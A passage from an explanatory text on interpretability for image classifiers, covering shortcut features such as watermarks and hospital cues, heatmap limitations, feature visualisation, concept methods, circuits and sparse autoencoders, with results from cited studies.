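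| The same 40, equal patch of background painted over | 95% | 90% |
| 160 horses without a logo | 85% | 90% |
| 200 cars, unaltered | 96% | 96% |
| The same 200 cars, logo pasted in | 30% | 96% |

Painting over a patch of background is a control. If that also lowered the accuracy to 40 per cent, the drop would be due to the paint rather than the missing logo.

It is important to measure the 40 marked photographs separately. Over all 200 horses, painting over the logos lowers the score of the network that uses them only from 87 to 76 per cent, because most of the pictures never had a logo.

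Adding the logo is worth doing as well because, as with the tank's tracks and barrel, removing redundant evidence may change nothing.

### A source tag on the horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a convolutional network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of small image patches. They were about equally good at finding horses. The network scored 81.6 out of 100 and the Fisher vector classifier scored 80.5.

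Heatmaps made with layer-wise relevance propagation showed that the network responded to the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier responded mostly to the lower left corner of the image. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag naming the source at the bottom, which had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, but the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed to "horse". These tests used individual pictures, but the average heatmap for the class was also brightest at the bottom and in the lower left corner, which is evidence that the classifier generally relied on the tag.

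Lapuschkin and colleagues first found the tag by looking at maps one at a time, which isn't practical for a large collection, so they developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. It shrinks all the maps to the same small size and sorts them by spectral clustering, which links each map to those most like it and splits the maps into groups where the links are weakest. The clustering also produces a list of numbers called eigenvalues, and the position of a large jump in the list suggests the number of groups. If the list began 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.4, the jump after the fourth number would suggest four groups.

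For the horse photographs, SpRAy found four strategies used by the classifier. One relied on the horse and rider, and another on hurdles and other surroundings of a riding competition. The other two relied on the source tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones.

SpRAy also found that the convolutional network used a proxy feature for aeroplanes. The network needed square pictures, so the engineers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at the border. In aeroplane photographs the border is usually sky, so the padding was an even blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this, so it is better evidence that clustering is useful than the horse example.

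### Chest X-rays that reveal the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, began by measuring accuracy instead of examining heatmaps. They trained convolutional networks to detect pneumonia in X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or both, and tested them on new patients from the same sources and from a hospital network in Indiana. The full collection contained 158,323 X-rays.

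They measured performance by the AUC, the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | – | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | – | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

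Despite its score of 0.931, the network trained on more data was hardly better than the others at finding pneumonia within either hospital. It scored only 0.733 on the NIH patients and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients.

The difference comes from comparing patients across hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2 per cent of those from the NIH. Of the two groups' X-rays in the full collection, about 91 per cent of those with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 per cent of those without it came from the NIH. If a program ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, it correctly orders the pairs in which the X-ray with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the one without is from the NIH. These make up 0.91 × 0.80, or 73 per cent, of all pairs of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without. Another quarter of the pairs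 come from the same hospital, and guessing gets half of those right, so the AUC is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they tried this on their test set.

A network could do the same only if it could tell the hospitals apart, so they trained one to do that. It correctly identified the source of 99.95 per cent of the NIH X-rays and 99.98 per cent of those from Mount Sinai.

This shows that the cue was available, but not that the pneumonia network used it. To test that, the researchers built new training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent. When the disease was roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the AUC on new patients from the same mixture was significantly higher than with a balanced set. The gain did not carry over to Indiana. Only the link between hospital and disease had changed, so this is strong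 evidence that the networks exploited it. The Indiana scores are less certain because that collection included only 39 cases of pneumonia.

Heatmaps would have been a poor way to discover this. Many regions of an X-ray indicated the hospital, so particularly influential details, such as the letters marking the patient's left or right side, stood out only after the researchers subtracted the average over the picture.

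DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found the same kind of problem in networks that detected COVID-19. The networks seemed accurate but relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and they failed in new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing on outside data isn't enough either. For example, if a second hospital marks its X-rays the same way as the first, a network that uses the marks will pass.

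### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately built a bad classifier to find out whether people would notice. They trained a logistic regression, a much simpler model than a convolutional network, on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the model predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

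The 27 participants first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were right, but the classifier labelled a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. At this point 10 participants trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using, though they suggested other patterns as well. After they saw heatmaps made with LIME, 3 trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow.

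That is a large change for a small study. However, everyone saw the explanations second, and no comparison group looked at the pictures again without them. Snow is also about as easy to spot as a proxy feature can be, since it fills much of the picture and everyone has a word for it. Nearly half the participants had thought of it without any help.

### When nobody knows what to look for

In a harder test, described in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted one of three cues in the training pictures: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. The pictures were photographs of dogs, X-rays of knees, and X-rays of hands to be sorted by bone age. Each cue appeared with only one class. The tag, for example, marked the hands of children who had not reached puberty.

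They then checked that the networks relied on the cue. They added it to pictures that lacked it and that the network had assigned to other classes. The spurious score is the share of these pictures that switched to the linked class. A network counted as reliant if it scored above 0.85. The comparison networks scored below 0.1 for every cue.

The heatmap methods were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. The researchers compared maps using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity where 1 means identical. The table gives some of the results for the tag.

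| What they compared | Gradient, hands | Guided backpropagation, hands | Gradient, dogs | Guided backpropagation, dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant network's map of a tagged picture, with an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Unaffected network's map of a tagged picture, with the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| The two networks' maps of a picture without the tag | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

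The heatmaps marked the tag both for networks that relied on it and for networks that ignored it. For dogs, the gradient maps of the network unaffected by the tag were slightly closer to the ideal. A bright tag on a heatmap is therefore a reason to try removing the tag, but it doesn't prove that the network uses it.

On pictures without the tag, guided backpropagation gave fairly similar maps for both networks, so the engineer would have had no warning. The gradient maps were less alike, but noise alone lowers SSIM, as Binder and colleagues objected. An engineer also doesn't usually have an unaffected network for comparison. None of the four methods worked reliably for the blurred background, even when the experimenters knew about the blur.

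Two other kinds of explanation had similar limits. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example pictures. It detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the researchers supplied them as concepts. When they supplied only ordinary medical concepts, the results for networks that relied on these cues were statistically indistinguishable from the results for networks that did not. Influence functions, which rank training pictures by their effect on a prediction, were informative only if the user started from a picture that contained the cue.

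The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median answers for networks that relied on a planted cue:

| Explanation shown | Not told about possible cues | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
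| Influence functions | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people a little more cautious, but only those who had both TCAV and the warning rejected the bad network. People shown influence functions gave the sound network a 3 too, so their caution had little to do with the defect.

An engineer who knows the cue knows which picture to explain and which class to ask about. Without that knowledge, if the tag is on 20 per cent of a class's pictures, ten randomly chosen pictures have an 89 per cent chance of including at least one tagged picture. If it is on 1 per cent, the chance is about 10 per cent. Making maps for the whole data set avoids this sampling problem. Adebayo and colleagues did not test clustering, so their result doesn't contradict the discovery of the blue strips. A person still has to recognise the cue in the maps, and blur is hard to recognise on any heatmap.

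*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It proposes a way to score all types of explanation on the same task, detecting a cue that the user doesn't know about, and argues that some may be effective. But if explanations differ measurably between a network that relies on the cue and one that doesn't, the difference is useful only to an engineer who has both networks or can recognise what an unaffected network's explanations would look like.

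### Tables of named parts

SpRAy groups maps by where they are bright, which is why it split the horse tag into two groups. If a watermark could appear in any corner, there would probably be a separate group for each. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, group by name instead. A segmentation program outlines parts of each picture, such as "eyes", "mane" or "watermark", and their Segment Attribution Table lists how bright the heatmap is in each part:

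score of a part = | sum of the heatmap values inside it / number of pixels inside it |.

In one example, the average scores were 0.0135 for the watermark, 0.0051 for the mane and 0.0013 for the hooves. Averaging over pixels favours small parts. If the watermark covered 400 pixels and the mane 3,000, their totals would be 5.4 and 15.3, so the mane would have contributed more overall.

To test the method, Hinns and Martens trained networks to tell horses from zebras and put watermarks in random corners of some of the zebra pictures. The tables clearly showed the watermark's influence once 15 per cent of the zebra pictures had one. The effect on accuracy was much slower to appear. Even at 25 per cent, accuracy differed by only 3.6 percentage points between test pictures with and without watermarks. When the proxy became strong enough, the network classified every picture with a watermark as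 a zebra and every other picture as a horse. It then scored 100 per cent on a test set in which the watermarks matched the labels and 50 per cent on one without any watermarks.

The early detection is impressive, but the test made it easier. The researchers gave the segmentation program a list of 12 parts to find, including "watermark", and made the tables from test pictures that all had the watermark. An engineer who didn't know about the watermark would have had neither advantage.

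The method of averaging the tables also matters when a cue is rare. Suppose the watermark is in only 20 of 100 pictures and scores 0.0135 in those. Averaging over the 20 keeps it at the top. Averaging over all 100, counting it as zero where it is missing, gives 0.0027 and puts it below the mane.

A second experiment, closer to an ordinary search, used photographs of actions. The training pictures linked each action to a setting, such as climbing to rock walls and diving to water. The researchers made a table for each of three actions in each of two networks, one of which had trained on more varied pictures. The person doing the action ranked first in only one of the six tables. Rock, water and sea generally had less influence on the network with the more varied training, which suggests that the tables measured a real difference.

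### Cues that have no outline

A segmentation program can't outline sharpness or contrast. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues found a way to include such cues in an explanation in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), later published in a journal as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025). Before a picture enters the model, they convert it into frequencies, from broad changes in brightness to the finest detail, and back into pixels. This doesn't change the model's output, but it lets relevance propagation divide that output among the frequencies as well as the pixels.

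They used this on a program that finds defective products by comparing each photograph, pixel by pixel, with photographs of sound ones. Much of the program's response to the background came from very fine detail. To confirm this, they shrank the photographs with a better resizing method that smooths such detail away. The share of defects the program missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent, although the pictures had improved. The F1 score of PatchCore, a more advanced detector that uses features from a convolutional network, also fell, from 0.92 to 0.85. This score combines missed defects and false alarms, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

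One can also search the data before training the network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses "shortcut detectives", networks that each look for one kind of cue. If a detective can separate X-rays with COVID-19 from those without, the cue is linked to the diagnosis. Detectives for sharpness and contrast could do this in COVIDx, a public collection put together by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes free tools that check large collections and suggest X-rays for a person to review. These checks can prevent a problem that heatmaps might miss later, but they don't show whether a particular network uses the cue, and someone has to think of each kind of cue in advance.

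### Proxy features in pretrained networks

Many engineers now use a network that somebody else has trained on a very large collection of pictures, rather than training a whole network themselves. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers called a representation, and the engineers train a small classifier on those lists. Any proxy feature in the representation can affect every classifier built on it.

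Kauffmann and colleagues examined four pretrained convolutional networks. CLIP was trained to match pictures with their captions, and PubMedCLIP was a version of CLIP trained further on medical images. SimCLR and Barlow Twins were trained to match two altered crops of the same picture. None of these networks produces a score for "truck" or "COVID-19", so the researchers explained the similarity between pairs of pictures instead. They multiplied the two pictures' representations number by number, added up the products, and used an extension of relevance propagation to divide the total among pairs of patches, one from each picture.

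PubMedCLIP represented two X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar largely because both had text printed on them. A classifier built on this network had an accuracy of 88.6 per cent, averaged over the two classes. Its test set included 70 X-rays without COVID-19, 45 from the NIH and 25 from a mixed collection that had also supplied all the positive cases. It classified all 45 NIH X-rays correctly but wrongly reported COVID-19 in 10 of the other 25, or 40 per cent. The false-positive rate across all 70 was only 14 per cent, so the overall results did not show how badly the classifier did on the more realistic X-rays.

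The explanations also suggested that CLIP used logos to recognise garbage trucks, and that all three general-purpose networks responded to the people in photographs of fish. The researchers tested this by adding a logo to every truck picture and keeping only the fish pictures that contained people, so that neither cue could help identify the class.

| Network | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, people in all |
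|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Same design, trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The logo result is clear, because only CLIP lost more than a percentage point. The fish result is less clear, because the network trained with labels also lost 2 points, which suggests that the pictures with people were somewhat harder for any network. Barlow Twins lost much more than that, at 7.5 points, but SimCLR lost only slightly more, at 3.6, as did CLIP, at 2.7.

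Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training tasks more than the data. CLIP is trained to match pictures with their captions, and text in a picture often helps with this, so CLIP learns to respond to text. SimCLR and Barlow Twins are trained to match two crops of the same photograph. They can often do this using a person in the middle of the photograph, without learning much about the fish.

Finally, they removed the feature maps in an early layer of CLIP that responded most strongly to text. Accuracy on the trucks with added logos rose from 80.5 to 85.0 per cent, and accuracy on the original pictures stayed about the same, at 85.2 per cent.

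## Picturing and naming the features inside a network

Kauffmann and colleagues could remove CLIP's text-sensitive feature maps because heatmaps had led them to suspect that CLIP was relying on text. An engineer without such a hint has hundreds of feature maps to examine in every layer, and a heatmap of a photograph doesn't show what any of them responds to. Researchers have tried to find out by making pictures that strongly activate one part of a network, and by matching parts of the network with words. In this work, a "unit" usually means one filter together with its feature map.

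### Growing a picture from noise

Feature visualisation is the synthesis of an image that makes a chosen unit respond strongly. Training adjusts the weights to suit the pictures. Feature visualisation leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture:

1. Start with random noise.
2. Run the network and record the unit's activation, averaged over its feature map.
3. Use backpropagation to find how the activation would change with each pixel.
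4. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and repeat many times.

This is gradient ascent, and each step follows the rule

new pixel = old pixel + step size × ∂activation / ∂pixel.

The edge filter with −1, 0 and 1 in each row gives a simple example if we use its total before the ReLU. We start with an even grey patch, with all pixels at 0.5, and a step size of 0.1. After one step, the left column falls to 0.4, the right column rises to 0.6, and the total rises from 0 to 0.6. After five steps, the left column is black, the right column is white and the total is 3, the highest possible, so the patch now shows an edge from dark to bright.

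Deeper in a network, the plain procedure fails. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah and colleagues show that it produces an image full of fine noise to which the network responds strongly. Pooling is partly to blame, as are convolutions that skip positions, because both leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. To get a recognisable picture, the engineer has to add a regulariser, a rule that favours some images over others. There are three main families:

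- Frequency penalties discourage differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the picture at each step. They suppress noise but also suppress real edges.
- Transformation robustness shifts, rotates or rescales the picture at random before each step. A pattern of one-pixel stripes reverses when it moves by one pixel, so its effects cancel over many steps, while a broad edge keeps most of its effect.
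- Learned priors restrict the search to pictures that resemble the output of a separate model of natural images. The results are the most realistic, but it is hard to tell which details come from the unit and which from the image model.

To picture a whole class, the engineer also chooses whether to maximise its score or its probability. Olah and colleagues got better pictures from the score. The usual explanation is that the procedure can raise the probability of "tank" by removing evidence for half-tracks instead of adding evidence for tanks. Olah and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that the softmax makes the search harder.

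### Real photographs, and units that respond to several things

A simpler method is to run the network on a large collection of photographs and pick out those that activate the unit most. These show what the unit responds to, but also whatever tends to accompany it. If a unit responds to caterpillar tracks, its top photographs may all contain mud too. A synthetic image should include mud only if the mud itself raises the activation.

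A single synthetic image may show only part of what a unit responds to. One image in *Feature Visualization* contains two eyes beneath downward curves, which suggests that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues then made several images at once and added a term that rewards differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so fur texture was a better description. The photographs that activated the unit most strongly supported this and included a spoon that resembled dog fur in colour and texture. However, the extra term can also introduce unrelated details, such as stray eyes.

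No single description fits some units, which researchers call polysemantic. Varied images for one unit showed cats, foxes and car bodies. Someone who saw only the cats and labelled the unit "cat" would misinterpret its response to photographs of cars.

### Can people predict what a unit will do?

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the pictures help people. Participants saw reference images for one unit of InceptionV1, a convolutional network also known as GoogLeNet, then chose which of two new photographs activated that unit strongly. Guessing would give the right answer 50 per cent of the time. The new photographs came from the extremes of the unit's activation range, which made the task as easy as possible. Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the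 second.

| Reference images | Correct with real photographs | Correct with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 92% ± 2 | 82% ± 4 |
| One strongly activating image | 73% ± 4 | 65% ± 5 |

The synthetic images helped, since people did little better than guessing without reference images. But photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, helped more. People were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. Experts did no better than lay people, and choosing units that Olah and colleagues had singled out as easy to interpret made no significant difference.

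Part of the advantage may come from the task. The reference and test photographs came from the same collection, so people could match a dog with a dog without knowing whether the unit responded to the ears, the fur or the grass. That is enough to predict the unit's response to similar photographs, but not to a dog on a beach.

In a larger experiment, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the same two-choice task to test whether networks had become easier to interpret as they improved. Their paper, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, compared nine networks, ranging in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Most had trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, but two had trained on 400 million images from the web. More than 1,900 online workers gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, of which about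 76,000 answers passed the quality checks.

With photographs as references, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformer were slightly harder, although most differences between networks were not statistically significant. Networks whose decisions resembled people's were no easier to interpret. Synthetic images again helped less than photographs. Those from a ResNet50 given robust training, which makes a network less sensitive to tiny alterations, were clearly better than those from the ordinary version, but still much less helpful than photographs.

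The scores depended heavily on the use of extreme test photographs. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with photographs at the 99th percentile of activation, which still activate the unit more strongly than 99 per cent of the collection. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic references it fell almost to chance. The researchers also checked whether a unit could respond to one thing at the very top of its range and to something else below it. They found that the distribution of activations had a single smooth peak, with no separate group at the top. So people who can recognise the photographs that activate a unit most may still know little about how it responds to the rest, which an engineer needs to know when looking for the cause of an ordinary mistake.

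### Synthetic images take a different path

Synthetic images have another problem, which is that the network may process them differently from photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this on the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit stands for a known class. They synthesised an image for "cat", for example, and compared the activations it caused in each earlier layer with those caused by photographs of cats. The comparison used a rank correlation, rescaled so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0:

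similarity = (r(synthetic, same class) − r(different classes)) / (r(same class) − r(different classes)).

Suppose that in one layer the correlation is 0.50 between two cat photographs, 0.30 between a cat and an aeroplane, and 0.32 between a cat and the synthetic cat. The similarity is then (0.32 − 0.30) / (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.1, so in that layer the synthetic cat is hardly closer to a real cat than an aeroplane is.

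The actual similarity was about zero over the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers is acceptable, since a synthetic cat needn't have the colours or lighting of a photograph. But the middle layers include units that supposedly respond to parts of objects, and a good synthetic image of a cat should activate much the same units there as a photograph of one. The synthetic image gets a high "cat" score in a different way, so it is poor evidence for how the network recognises real cats. The test covered one network and one popular way of making the images, and other regularisers might do better.

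The same work includes a proof that better regularisers can't solve the problem completely. Feature visualisation at best finds the inputs that give a unit its highest and lowest activations, which reveal little about the activations in between. For example, two units that compute x¹⁰ and x⁰·¹ for an input x between 0 and 1 are both lowest at 0 and highest at 1, so their visualisations are identical. At x = 0.5, however, their outputs are 0.001 and 0.93. Geirhos and colleagues show that, for neural networks in general, no way of reading the visualisations can guarantee a better prediction of a unit's activation than guessing the midpoint between its highest and lowest values. Like the theorem on complete and linear heatmaps, this result concerns the worst case, and people did beat chance in the experiments with InceptionV1. Someone with access to a network's weights can also deliberately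 make its visualisations misleading while hardly changing how it classifies photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always looking at photographs as well.

### Scoring a unit against a dictionary

Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the person's impression with a score. It needs a collection of pictures in which people have outlined and labelled many things, such as wheels, windows and grass. For each unit, the program sets a threshold that only the top 0.5 per cent of its activations exceed. It enlarges the feature maps to the size of the pictures, marks the areas above the threshold and compares them with the outlines. The score is the overlap measure that Saporta and colleagues used for X-rays, the shared area divided by the total area covered, with the pixels added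 up over the whole collection. Here is a very small collection for a unit that might respond to wheels:

| Picture | Marked by the unit | Labelled "wheel" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 500 | 600 | 300 |
| Bicycle | 400 | 800 | 200 |
| Round clock | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,200 | 1,400 | 500 |

The overlap is 500 / (1,200 + 1,400 − 500) = 0.24. The program repeats this for every label and names the unit after the best match. The clock lowers the score for "wheel". This is useful because a person who saw only cars and bicycles would not have known that the unit also responds to clocks.

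Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its overlap with a label exceeded 0.04, a lenient standard. If the unit and the label each cover 10,000 pixels and share 800, the overlap is 800 / 19,200, or just over 0.04. The unit then gets the label's name even though 92 per cent of the area it marks contains something else. The method also can't identify anything missing from its dictionary. Unless somebody has labelled a hospital's X-ray markers, a unit that responds to them will get the name of something else or no name.

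### Concepts as directions

A name may also fit a combination of units better than any single unit. If a layer has 512 units, their activations at one position define a point in a 512-dimensional space. Each unit corresponds to a direction in that space, as does each combination of units. Olah and colleagues added a unit for "black and white" to one for "mosaic", visualised the sum and got a black-and-white mosaic. They also found that randomly chosen directions often seemed interpretable, though less often than single units did.

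TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, lets the user define a direction by example. To find out whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, the user collects pictures of stripes and a set of random pictures, and records the activations of one layer for both. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the two groups, and the direction that leads most directly from "random" to "stripes" is the concept vector. The program then asks whether a small move in that direction would raise the zebra score:

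sensitivity = Σ ∂(zebra score)/∂(activation of unit k) × concept vector(k), summed over all units k.

Suppose a layer has two units and the concept vector for "stripes" is (0.8, 0.6). A zebra photograph with a gradient of (2, −1) has a sensitivity of 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, so more "stripes" would raise its zebra score. One with a gradient of (−1, 1) has a sensitivity of −0.2. If 85 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive sensitivity, the TCAV score is 0.85. This score depends only on how often the effect is positive, so a concept that barely matters can still score 0.85. A meaningless direction may also score this high by chance, so the user has to repeat the procedure with different random pictures and compare the results.

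The need to supply examples is why TCAV failed to expose planted cues when Adebayo and colleagues gave it only ordinary medical concepts. Later methods extract the concepts from the network instead. CRAFT, published in 2023, cuts crops from pictures of one class and arranges their activations in a table, with one row per crop. It then looks for a few patterns that reproduce the table when added together in different amounts, none of them negative:

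```
              activations    amounts      patterns
crop 1          4  2  0        2  0       A:  2  1  0
crop 2          0  1  3        0  1       B:  0  1  3
crop 3          4  3  3        2  1
```

Crop 3 contains two parts of pattern A and one of pattern B: 2 × (2, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 3) = (4, 3, 3). Each pattern is a candidate concept. A person looks at the crops that contain the most of it and names it. The program varies the amounts to measure how much each pattern affects the class score. If a pattern seems to mix several things, CRAFT can repeat the process in an earlier layer, where they may still be separate. It can also mark where each pattern occurs in a picture. CRAFT could reveal a concept nobody had thought of, but someone still has to choose how many patterns to extract and recognise what the crops have in common.

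### Circuits in InceptionV1

Naming a unit after what it responds to does not explain how the network computes that response. To explain this, researchers study circuits, groups of connected units that together perform a particular function. A well-known example, which Olah and colleagues described in 2020, is a car detector in the middle of InceptionV1. It takes input from window, car body and wheel detectors in the previous layer. Windows raise its activation when they are in the upper part of the image area it covers and reduce it when they are in the lower part, while wheels have the opposite effect.

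This explanation goes further than a heatmap that marks the wheels because it specifies how the wheels have to be arranged, which anyone can test by turning a photograph upside down. It also takes much more work. GoogLeNet has about 7,000 units, and Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that just measuring how well people can interpret each one would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. Circuits connect those units in far more than 7,000 ways.

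In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly respond to dogs. This is probably due to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by letting features share them. Sharing causes few errors here because cars and dogs seldom fill the same part of a photograph, but it makes the individual units hard to name.

### Splitting mixed units with sparse autoencoders

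A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to separate features that share units. Its input is the list of activations from one layer, and it has to reproduce that list as its output. In between is a much longer list of new features, and training penalises the autoencoder for using many of them at once:

loss = (activations − reconstruction)² + λ × Σ feature values.

The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and λ sets how strongly the second term favours using few features.

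Suppose a cat activates only the first of two units, a fox activates only the second, and a car activates both. The autoencoder might learn these as the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). If a photograph gives activations of (2.8, 2.8), the autoencoder can reproduce them exactly with either 2.8 of "cat" and 2.8 of "fox", which adds up to 5.6, or 4 of "car". The penalty is lower for 4, so it uses "car", although neither unit represents a car on its own.

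In the same example, a photograph of a cat beside a fox could produce the same activations, and the autoencoder would again report a car, this time wrongly. The method assumes that few features occur together, which is usually reasonable but isn't guaranteed for any one picture. The reconstruction is rarely perfect, so the features omit some of what the layer computes. Retraining the autoencoder from different random weights can also give a different set of features.

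Researchers developed these tools mainly for language models and have since applied them to image networks. People usually name each feature after looking at the photographs that activate it most, but these strong examples are again a poor guide to weaker responses. Sparsity alone doesn't make a feature easy to understand either. When Zimmermann and colleagues examined ordinary units, those that responded to few photographs were not noticeably easier for people to interpret. Autoencoder features might still be easier to interpret because they separate mixtures, but researchers would need to test that with people.

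Engineers can test what a feature means by changing it, which they can't do by only looking at pictures. An engineer who suspects that a feature means "text" can set it to zero, convert the features back into activations and run the rest of the network. If this lowers the "garbage truck" score for a truck with a logo but not for one without, the result supports the name.

### Putting names on the heatmap

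Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, combine concept vectors with heatmaps, so that the user sees both a name and a place. Their program works as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, lists visual attributes for each class. For "golden retriever" these include "floppy ears" and "black nose".
2. A segmentation program tries to outline each attribute in the photographs. ConEx keeps those that appear in at least 15 per cent of the class's pictures and overlap sufficiently with the object. This left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet.
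3. For each concept, it averages the activations of 100 outlined examples and subtracts the average for 100 examples of other concepts. The difference is the concept vector.
4. It uses the vector to weight the feature maps of a new photograph, much as Grad-CAM does with gradients, which gives a map of where the concept is present.
5. It multiplies this map by one made with layer-wise relevance propagation, so that an area lights up only if the concept is present and the area contributed to the class score.
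6. It blacks out the concept, measures the relative drop in the class probability and uses the drop as the concept's weight in the final heatmap.

If blacking out the ears lowers the probability of "golden retriever" from 90 to 60 per cent, their weight is (90 − 60) / 90 = 0.33.

On ImageNet with a ResNet50, ConEx scored 59.1 on insertion, where higher is better, and 8.5 on deletion, where lower is better. Iterated Integrated Attributions, an earlier method from the same group, scored 58.0 and 9.5, and Grad-CAM scored 54.8 and 12.7. ConEx also did best on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds whose beaks, wings and other parts an experimenter can remove. This is better evidence of faithfulness than the ImageNet scores, because removing a wing from an artificial bird doesn't leave an unnatural patch. But the researchers gave ConEx the list of parts for this test, so the result doesn't show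 whether GPT-4o would have found the right ones.

They also showed 58 people photographs with one concept highlighted and asked which of five explanations matched it. People were right 72.1 per cent of the time with ConEx, 58.5 per cent with ACE, which groups image segments automatically, and 34.3 per cent with another concept method, MCD. The comparison favours ConEx, but the absolute scores are hard to judge because participants could choose up to three of the five answers, or none, and the paper gives no chance level. One random choice would include the right answer 20 per cent of the time, and three would include it 60 per cent of the time.

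Elisha and colleagues acknowledge that ConEx is slower than Grad-CAM, depends on the segmentation program and can't yet make these maps for vision transformers. For anyone searching for proxy features, its choice of concepts is a more serious limitation. GPT-4o lists what a person would expect to see in a golden retriever, and the overlap condition favours things that lie on the dog. A source tag in the corner of a horse photograph would probably fail both steps. Elisha and colleagues suggest that explanations grounded in human concepts may reduce the influence of spurious correlations. That may be true of the explanation, but the network would still use the tag.

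### Features that no picture can convey

Every method so far relies on a person recognising something, whether in a picture or by its name. This may be impossible for the features in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who altered training pictures imperceptibly and gave them labels that look wrong to a person. Besides CIFAR-10, they used a reduced version of ImageNet, where the accuracy on ordinary pictures was higher:

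| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards one fixed wrong class and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

They explain the results by "non-robust" features. A feature is robust if it still predicts the label after an opponent has altered each picture in the worst permitted way:

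average of [the smallest value of label × *f*(altered picture)] > 0.

A non-robust feature predicts the label in untouched pictures but fails this test.

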